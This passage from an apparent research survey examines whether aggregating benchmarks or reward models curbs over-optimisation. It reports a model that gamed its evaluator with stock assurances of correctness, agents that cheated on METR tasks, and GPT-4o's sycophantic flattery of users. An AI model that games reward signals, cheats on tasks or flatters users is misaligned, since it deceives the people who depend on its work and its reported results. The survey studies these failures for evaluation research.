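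$\rho$ is the correlation between the benchmarks' errors, so it would also be wrong to use the correlation between their scores. If 40 benchmarks all measured the same ability perfectly, their scores would correlate perfectly and the formula would count them as a single benchmark, even though there would be no errors to average out. Measuring the correlation between errors requires independent evidence of quality.

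Benchmarks can be more varied than a panel of language-model judges. A confident tone may raise every AI judge's score, but it won't make a wrong number match an answer key or make broken code run. An index that combines exact answers, program tests and human votes may therefore have less shared error than a panel of judges. Varying the subjects is not enough, though, because tests of different abilities can still share a format such as multiple choice.

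The bound for selection carries over less well. Versions of one model tend to have similar errors, so a developer choosing among 30 versions has less error to exploit than someone choosing among 30 unrelated answers. But training can create errors that no earlier version had. Afrin and Shihab extend their result to adaptive searches, but only if the errors stay within the same limits at each step. They note that this condition can fail when a model trains against the judges.

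### Training against several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied the effects of optimising the combined score of several reward models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people.

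They compared three ways of combining the five scores. The first is the mean, and the second is the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-\bar r)^2.$$

An invented example with $\lambda = 0.5$ shows how the three rules differ:

| Answer | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Uncertainty-weighted |
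|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Q | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| R | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

One reward model overrates P so much that P beats Q on the mean. The other two rules correctly prefer Q. All five models overrate R, so R comes first under every rule even though it is the worst answer.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty) improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality eventually fell as the search grew under the mean, but not under the other two rules. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward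 model, stopping it required a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced the gain in quality.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the uncertainty penalty. Training on the mean apparently moved the language model towards answers like P, which some reward models overrated and others did not.

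*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also reports answers like R. The researchers used human preferences and varied how much the reward models had in common. In some ensembles, the reward models started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Other ensembles used five models pretrained separately, also with different seeds.

Ensembles of reward models gave better results when their members were pretrained separately, evidently because members that shared a pretrained model also shared some of its errors. In one summarisation test, the best-of-n summary beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

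Some faults remained even in the more varied ensembles. Training on helpfulness scores made the language model write lists in about half its answers, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers in that data, so annotators had not favoured them. Training for general quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble gave the changed outputs higher scores.

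Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can disagree about borderline answers and still make the same mistakes on answers far from their training data. Optimisation moves a language model towards such answers. The reward models they studied had at most 3 billion parameters and are now old, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current systems.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, provide a more recent case with an exact measure of quality. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without using the answers. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". At first this raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost as well as training on the real answers did.

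When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with empty assurances that its answers were correct. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from the model in training and three fixed models from other families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed as the average reward rose. The model had learned stock phrases that raised its scores from most of the four evaluators.

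Outside evidence did help. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% largely prevented the collapse. This fits the proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. However, the experiment used small models and one kind of problem, and one of the four evaluators was changing along with the model it judged. A panel of stronger, fixed evaluators might have delayed the collapse.

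### When developers optimise for an average

In these experiments a training algorithm found the faults in the average. A developer who wants a higher place on an index has a similar incentive, and can decide how much work to put into each benchmark. If $t_b$ is the time spent on benchmark $b$, $g_b(t_b)$ the resulting gain in points and $w_b$ the benchmark's weight, the index rises by

$$\sum_b w_b\,g_b(t_b).$$

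With a fixed amount of time and diminishing returns, the developer should spend the next hour on the benchmark where $w_b\,g_b'(t_b)$, the weighted gain per hour, is largest. This calculation doesn't include how useful the points are to anyone.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees with several tasks. If an employer pays a bonus for the tasks that are easy to measure, employees will neglect the others. Their example was teachers, who may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking if they are paid by their pupils' test results. Weak incentives, or even a fixed salary, can then work better than a large bonus.

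Suppose an index is the average of 40 benchmark scores, and that a month of general research would raise a model's score on each benchmark, and therefore the index, by 1 point. Suppose also that a week spent making practice material for one benchmark would raise that score by 20 points and the index by 0.5. A developer who spent the month preparing for four benchmarks would raise the index by 2 points, twice as much as the research would.

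A broader index reduces this incentive. With 400 benchmarks, the same four weeks of preparation would add only 0.2 points, while the research would still add 1. This advantage of averaging many tests doesn't depend on errors cancelling.

However, training in test technique that raised every score by 2 points would add 2 points to either index. As an index gets broader, preparing for individual tests becomes less worthwhile, but general test technique keeps its full value. A developer who wants to raise the index without improving the model would therefore switch from preparing for individual tests to training in general technique. The calculation at the start of this section treated $\rho$ as fixed, but this switch would raise it. Going from 40 benchmarks with independent errors to 400 whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would increase the index's typical error from 0.8 points to 2.2.

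That prediction is based on incentives, and none of the experiments above tested it on companies that build models. It also assumes that such a technique exists and takes less work than real improvement. The technique should be harder to find the more the tests differ in format and marking.

### Using a minimum or a concave rule

The mean lets a developer make up for a weak result with a gain anywhere else. The minimum counts only the weakest result. Between the two are concave rules, which reward a gain on a low score more than an equal gain on a high one. The geometric mean is an example, because it averages the logarithms of the scores. Suppose a model scores 60 on all 40 benchmarks, and then one of three things happens:

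| Change | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores rise by 20 | +1.0 | +0.9 | 0 |
| All 40 scores rise by 4 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| A faulty benchmark lowers one score to 20 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −40 |

The two inflated scores do not affect the minimum, but a single faulty benchmark can ruin it. The minimum is also noisier than the mean: for 40 independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest error has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, three times that of the mean. The lowest error is also about 11 points below zero on average, but this matters less because it affects all models alike.

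Using the lowest benchmark score as the aggregate, instead of the average, would still give developers an incentive to prepare for tests. A developer would prepare for the benchmark with the lowest score, because each point gained on it would raise the aggregate by a full point until another benchmark became the lowest. The lowest raw score would usually come from the hardest benchmark, so an evaluator would have to put the scores on a comparable scale before taking the minimum.

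Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a concave rule for reward models. For each property, such as helpfulness, they choose a reference answer that is good enough. If $r_i$ is the answer's reward for property $i$ and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's reward, the combined score is

$$u = \sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

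In the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that someone would prefer the answer to the reference on that property. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so a high total means the answer is probably good on every property at once. This interpretation assumes that, for a given answer, judgements on different properties are independent.

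Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training on the sum would favour neither. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the new rule favours the balanced answer. The new rule also gives much less reward for improving what is already good. With a KL penalty weight of 1, raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% makes an answer ten times as likely relative to another under raw rewards, but only 1.01 times as likely under the new rule.

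Wang and colleagues trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless. Their rule beat weighted sums of the raw rewards, even when the weight was chosen for the best result. The difference was largest after heavy optimisation, where the raw rewards led to over-optimisation. In runs with a single reward, the rule also reduced the use of lists and of stock advice to consult a professional. Once an answer scores well, adding more of either brings little further reward, so the rule can reduce these habits without identifying them as faults.

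The success criterion favoured the new rule, because an answer counted as a success if it beat the original model's median on both properties, which is close to what the rule optimises. The reward model that judged the answers had learned from the same set of human preferences as the reward models used in training, so it may have shared some of their errors.

For a benchmark index, a similar rule would set a good-enough score for each test and give little credit above it. Developers would then have less reason to prepare for tests on which their models already do well. But someone would have to choose those scores, and a rule that suits a user who needs every skill would be wrong for one who needs a model that excels at programming.

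The evidence on using the minimum score across reward models is mixed. It did better than the mean when Coste and colleagues used noisy labels and best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the alternatives overall, though slightly better than the mean for small reward models on one summarisation task. This may be because the minimum helps most when individual reward models make large errors that the others don't share.

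A newer comparison indirectly favours the mean over the minimum. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained one language model on the mean score of four reward models and another on the minimum, then compared each with a language model trained on a reward model of their own design. Another language model judged the answers. The model trained on the mean won 17.6% of its comparisons and lost 22.0%, with the rest tied. The model trained on the minimum won 11.5% and lost 28.3%.

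Choosing a different rule can't remove an error that affects every score. Rentschler and Roberts already used a concave rule, averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities. Under that rule, four evaluators that each gave a solution a 50% chance of being correct would produce a higher reward than three that gave it 99% and one that gave it 1%. Accuracy still collapsed, because an evaluator can lower a wrong solution's reward only if it detects that the solution is wrong.

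## Whether current aggregate scores hide the divergence

Without a direct measure of true quality, it's hard to tell whether optimisation has distorted current indexes. The evidence for trusting them comes mostly from agreement among benchmarks and from one comparison of an index with an external measurement.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in its database. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI cites this agreement as its reason for combining the scores into a single index.

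If scores are normally distributed, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They therefore disagree on about 23% of pairs. Agreement is 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a test makes little difference.

Some of these correlations rest on very few models, since Epoch AI required only five in common for each pair of benchmarks. Two unrelated benchmarks with five models in common have a 12% chance of a rank correlation of 0.7 or more. The median over many pairs is steadier than any single correlation, but taking the median doesn't correct for which models people chose to test.

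The wide range of release dates is a bigger problem, as Epoch AI itself notes. Its data on one test cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer of those two higher. Suppose that average scores on two benchmarks rise by 10 points a year over five yearly generations of models, and that within each generation the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation over all five generations is then 0.89, even though one score doesn't help predict the other among models from the same year.

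Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much release dates matter in results from Artificial Analysis. The main analysis covers 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort, so there are fewer than 96 models. The average rank correlation was 0.79. Zhu then extracted three factors, which are hidden quantities that several scores depend on. The first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share, and release date alone explained half of the differences between models on this factor.

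When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to about 60%. Release dates therefore explain some of the agreement, but a strong common factor remains. The adjustment also removes real progress, because later models are usually better. Kearns had earlier made a similar adjustment for model size on a different leaderboard, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

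*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Those scores came from Artificial Analysis too, so this isn't independent confirmation. The paper treats the factor both as evidence of a general capability and as a weakness of current evaluation, since many of the benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

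### Predicting scores from other scores

If benchmarks largely repeat each other, a model's missing scores should be predictable from the ones it has. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested this on a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They found public scores for 2,604 (23.3%) of the model-benchmark pairs. About four in five of these scores came from developers' own publications.

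Their method, BenchPress, converts each percentage score $s$ to $\log\frac{s}{100-s}$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, it predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \mu + a_m + c_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far the model's own average lies above it, and $c_b$ is the same for the benchmark. The last two terms adjust for particular strengths. For example, a model with a high $u_{m1}$ does better than expected from its average on benchmarks with a high $v_{b1}$.

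Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because a simpler version of the method, without the averages, predicted hidden scores best with two. They conclude that two numbers largely determine a model's scores, although their final formula uses three numbers per model, the third being the model's average.

With half of each model's scores hidden, predictions of the missing scores had a median error of 4.6 points. The predictions also mostly preserved rankings. The table completed with them ordered 92.1% of pairs correctly when the two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, compared with 83.8% of all pairs that weren't tied.

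Some of the other results look better than they are. With only five known benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), the median error was 3.93 points. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected those five using the same table on which they measured the error, as they acknowledge, and the median counts the known scores as predictions with zero error.

Counting known scores as zero errors matters more in the test on 27 newer models, where the method had only data on older models and a few of each new model's scores. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. For a model with 25 scores, ten known scores add ten zeros to the list of errors, so the median is the third-smallest of the 15 real errors.

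The other evidence for two factors comes from parts of the table with no gaps. Two factors explained over 90% of the variance in each part, but each had few benchmarks or few models. One had 13 benchmarks and only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors had much less to explain there than in a full table.

Even a median error of 4.6 points is large enough to hide moderate inflation, because an inflated score would look like one of BenchPress's ordinary misses. Olmo 3 gained 4.5 points on ZebraLogic in the training stage whose data contained copies of the puzzles, and the largest gaps on GSM1k were about 8 points.

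Accurate prediction also doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that their method will accurately predict scores on a poorly constructed benchmark. Inflation can even make scores easier to predict. If developers who prepare for one mathematics test usually prepare for all of them, a high score on one will predict high scores on the others, whatever the model's ability. BenchPress can still save money on testing, which is what Zeng and Papailiopoulos built it for.

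### What the common factor could be

A strong common factor could come from capability, from test preparation that raises many scores at once, or from a mixture. Suppose each benchmark's scores have a variance of 100, of which 75 is common to all benchmarks. If the common variance comes entirely from capability, the average of many benchmarks measures capability almost perfectly. If 50 comes from capability and 25 from test preparation, and the two are uncorrelated, the average has a correlation of $\sqrt{50/75}$, or 0.82, with capability. We should then expect only two thirds of a model's lead to reflect capability. The benchmarks correlate at 0.75 with each other in both cases, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

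Quality and test technique may also be correlated, because a rich company can afford both more research and more practice material. If the two rise together, an index will rank models correctly but exaggerate the differences between them and the speed of progress. The ranking goes wrong when developers with weaker models prepare more for the tests, as Epoch AI suspects some makers of open-weight models do.

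One way to investigate this is to give every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 open models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on that benchmark. They measured agreement between benchmark rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

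After the training, the average $\tau$ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had been the biggest outlier, and its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. A single component explained 86% of the variance in scores after the training.

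Zhang and colleagues describe the original rankings, which have a $\tau$ of 0.52, as contradictory, while Epoch AI describes a median rank correlation of 0.73 as a high degree of agreement. For normally distributed scores, a $\tau$ of 0.52 is equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.71, so both are describing almost the same amount of agreement.

The common factor became stronger after the models had equal practice. Equal practice should have weakened it if it came mainly from some models having practised more for every test, so this is evidence that the factor is mostly ability and that unequal preparation had made the benchmarks disagree. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar effect on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, using a method that needs no training questions. Zhang and colleagues also found that a base model's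 skill at predicting text before the extra training was a good guide to its test results afterwards.

This is the best evidence here that the common factor is real, but it comes from small models. They ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a factor of 200, so size may account for much of the common factor. A few rounds of fine-tuning may also fail to even out habits that a leading model has acquired during long reinforcement learning. The results also show how well models can do after training on a task, whereas most users use them without that training.

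Even if the factor reflects only capability, it may combine several abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, contrasts two possible explanations. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want all of them.

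Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters to anyone who uses an index to predict performance on tasks that no benchmark covers. A rise in the index would predict improvement on those tasks in the deep world, but in the contingent world performance on them would improve only if developers had worked on them too.

### What the single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues checked how well their index's formula predicts the scores that went into it. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.71$). For those with more than 40, the average was 81%.

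SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, a test that uses images, were among the exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

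Burnham looked for a wider pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of it and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was borderline significant compared with random data. Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
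| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 had the lowest value. Burnham estimated many missing scores from those of similar benchmarks or models, which adds some uncertainty to a component that was already close to noise.

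Claudiness looks more like specialisation than over-optimisation of a particular test, because the benchmarks with positive weights involve quite different tasks, and an answer memorised from one wouldn't help on another. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, four of the five models with the highest values on the second factor were also versions of Claude, but that factor contrasted coding and long documents with web search and competition mathematics, so it isn't the same factor as Claudiness.

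A residual on a single benchmark is harder to interpret. A high one may not reflect a strength on that benchmark, because the index measures each model against its own other results. Suppose two models both score 70% on coding and mathematics, but the first scores 70% on vision and the second 40%. The second model's average is 60%, which makes its coding look 10 points better than expected. Claudiness could likewise come as much from weak vision as from strong agent skills.

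Epoch AI published index values alongside scores on three benchmarks, which show how large the differences can be. These four open models had nearly the same index value:

| Model | Released | Index | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 114.0 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | September 2024 | 113.6 | 84% |
| Qwen-14B | September 2023 | 113.4 | 61% |
| InternLM-20B | September 2023 | 113.0 | 63% |

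Qwen2.5-Coder, the newest model, is 21 to 30 points ahead on GSM8K, even though its GSM8K score already contributes to its index value. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had a similar lead on this test, but that it disappeared after equal training. Qwen2.5-Coder may therefore have been trained more on such problems, or it may be better at mathematics than at most other things. The index value of 113.6 alone does not reveal this lead.

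Stronger models with the same index value can also score differently on a single benchmark. GPT-5 nano at medium effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking time both had an index value of 139.2, but on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-5 nano scored 74% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58%.

Across whole benchmarks, the index had a median rank correlation of 0.90 with its inputs, but its correlation with one of them was only 0.46. A high correlation is partly automatic because each input helps to determine the index. An average of 39 unrelated scores would have a correlation of only 0.16 with each of them, but this would rise to 0.5 for an average of four, and Ho and colleagues included models with as few as four scores.

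Zhu tested whether several factors hold useful information that one doesn't. The test hid each of four economic benchmarks (those that imitate paid professional or agentic work) in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. Predictions from three factors had a smaller squared error than predictions from one, by about 4% of the variation in scores. This held for the linear methods, which were the most accurate, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions on the other eight benchmarks, so a single number seems to lose a little information about both groups.

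None of these analyses compared benchmarks with held-out sets, as Thankaraj and colleagues did in their audit of open-weight models.

### Time horizons as an outside check

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues used it to check their index against something that wasn't then among its inputs. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measurements, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The fitted formula, with the horizon in minutes, was

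$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58},$$

where $C_m$ is a model's capability. This gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5.

The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Only 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and their median was 62%. SWE-bench Verified gave worse predictions than assuming the same horizon for every model. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. Combining benchmarks therefore helped predict a separate measurement, which is better evidence than any correlation among the benchmarks.

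The result is less useful for comparing models of the same age. Index values and time horizons both rise over the years, so the earlier problem with release dates applies here too. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other. By the formula, a 0.2-unit increase roughly doubles the time horizon, which is small compared with the roughly 50-fold change from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An index could therefore predict most of the long-term trend and still rank those ten models badly.

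The check is also no longer independent. Epoch AI's analysis of correlations lists METR's time horizons among the benchmarks that the index uses, so any new comparison of the index with those time horizons would partly compare the index with itself.

Time horizons can also be unreliable. METR calculates them from many tasks, most of which are scored by programs, and agents sometimes cheat. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. They differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

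The way cheating is scored can change an agent's measured time horizon, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves 7 properly, fails 7 and cheats on 6. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 35%, so its horizon is probably below 20 hours. Excluding the cheating runs raises the rate to 50%, which puts the horizon at about 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 65% and the horizon is longer.

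For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. In the formula Ho and colleagues fitted, a factor of 24 corresponds to 0.86 units of capability, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This extrapolates well beyond the horizons the formula was fitted to, so the comparison is rough. METR had warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it doesn't regard the June figures as robust.

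The best way to score cheating depends on the purpose. Counting it as failure suits someone who wants to know what work the model will do as asked. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Someone who sees only one of the three numbers can't tell that it depends on how cheating was scored. An index that uses time horizons as an input has the same problem, because the scoring choice affects one component of its average.

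### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several favourable measurements can miss the same fault, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

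The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so this was over-optimisation of a learned proxy in a product with a very large number of users.

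Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which are run without real users, generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. In A/B tests, where a small share of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, the people who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the measurements were positive. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

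OpenAI told models to avoid sycophancy in its guidelines for model behaviour, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases specifically measured it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. It also concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

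Averaging the results wouldn't have helped, because the offline tests didn't measure the fault and the fault may have improved the A/B results. The thumbs-up ratings used in training and the A/B tests used to approve the update both depended on whether users liked the answers, so a habit they liked in the short term could improve both results even if it was bad for users. The testers' doubts were the only evidence against the update, and they had no score that OpenAI could have included in an average.

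## Ways to detect and limit the divergence

Most checks for inflated scores compare two results, such as a model's scores on a public test and a new one. The comparison can't detect anything that raises both results equally, so an evaluator needs a second result that the suspected error doesn't affect. Such a result is fairly easy to find when the error is confined to one benchmark, but much harder when many benchmarks share it.

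| Check | What the evaluator compares | Error on one benchmark | Error shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | Old and new wording of a question | Finds part of it | Misses most of it |
| New questions of the same kind | Public test and held-out twin | Finds leaks, may miss practice | Finds it only if leaks caused it |
| Leaving one benchmark out | One benchmark and the rest | Finds it if large | Misses it |
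| Score profile | Groups of tasks or benchmarks | Shows where a gain is, not why | Misses it |
| Different format or real work | Benchmarks and outside evidence | Finds it | Finds it unless the new evidence has the same fault |

### Rewording public questions

The cheapest held-out twin is a reworded copy of the original test. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, describe an audit that needs only a model's right and wrong answers. Each public question gets two new versions with the same numbers, facts and answer. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's advantage on question $i$ is

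$$D_i = Y_{i,\text{public}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Y_{i,\text{new 1}} + Y_{i,\text{new 2}}).$$

A model that gets the public version of a question and one of the new versions right has an advantage of 0.5 on that question. The audit averages this advantage over all the questions.

Rewording can make a question slightly harder, which would look like contamination. Opoku and Banahene therefore also wrote questions that had never been public and reworded those in the same way. Any advantage on the original versions of these control questions must come from the rewording. They claim a problem only if the advantage on the benchmark's original questions is clearly above zero both before and after correcting for this effect, with 2 points of leeway in case the control questions behave differently.

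To test the method, they trained two small models on audit questions and compared them with copies trained on other arithmetic. Over ten runs, the exact public wording gave SmolLM2-360M an advantage of 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.4. The advantage for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 4.3 points, but its interval ran from −1.8 to 10.4. The audit therefore clearly detected the leak only in SmolLM2-360M.

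They then audited five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC. The estimates ranged from −2.5 to 4.5 points, and none was clearly different from zero. The first GSM8K runs had cut off many long answers. Allowing longer ones raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 71% to 93% but didn't change the conclusion for any model.

This result is much weaker than it looks, because in simulations with a planted advantage of 10 points, the full rule raised an alarm in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. The uncorrected comparison detected the advantage at least 96% of the time, but it can't separate contamination from the effect of rewording. The correction was imprecise because it used only 60 control questions for GSM8K and 40 for ARC.

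A bigger problem is that models can apply what they memorised to new wording. Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 GSM8K questions to each of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and kept another 100 for comparison. On average, the leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on reworded versions that the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two wordings measures only the 6-point difference, so it misses about three quarters of the effect (the interval runs from half to all of it). One model gained slightly more on the reworded questions than on the leaked ones, which would have looked like evidence against contamination.

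On ARC, a leak raised the score by 49 points, but the audit found a gap of only −2 points between the original and reworded questions because it had kept the original answer options. When the options were also rewritten, the leak still raised the score by about 20 points.

If the benefit of other contamination carries over to reworded questions to the same extent, a model that scores 5 points lower on them could have gained about 20 points from contamination. Nobody knows whether it does, since the models tested were small and their training data had a high concentration of leaked questions. Still, similar scores on the original and reworded questions show only that the exact wording gave the model little extra help. The audit is cheap because a language model drafted the new versions and the models ran on free cloud computing.

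### What new questions add

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) used reworded and newly written questions to test whether contamination changes rankings. The study reanalysed existing results for 47 public models on four benchmarks and needed only a laptop. The ranking on the original questions correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on reworded questions and at 0.972 with the ranking on new ones. Only three of the 188 model-benchmark pairs looked inflated on both comparisons. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half the questions.

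This is good evidence that contamination hadn't reordered those models, all from 2024 or earlier. It doesn't support the first half of the title. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raised all the models' scores by similar amounts, but they acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise common to every model. The same results would appear if hardly any were contaminated. The evidence that scores were inflated at all comes from other studies.

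New questions are worth the extra work because they can reveal contamination that a comparison of original and reworded questions misses. In one experiment, that comparison showed no sign of contamination in models trained on the reworded questions, yet those models scored 33 points higher on the reworded questions than on new ones.

Writing a new test by hand, as with GSM1k, is expensive, and the test can still fail to detect that a model has practised that type of question, as Olmo 3's gain on unseen murder mysteries showed. Changing the setting or format of the questions exposes more of this practice but makes it harder to ensure that the original and new tests are equally difficult. Evaluators can help correct for this by running an older version of the model on both tests and comparing gains instead of raw scores, as the Inflation Score does.

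### Private and refreshed tests

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret is meant to prevent contamination. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the questions, answers and scoring rules private while publishing the benchmark's design, which covers what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose organisers protect the questions but publish studies of how well scores predict university grades.

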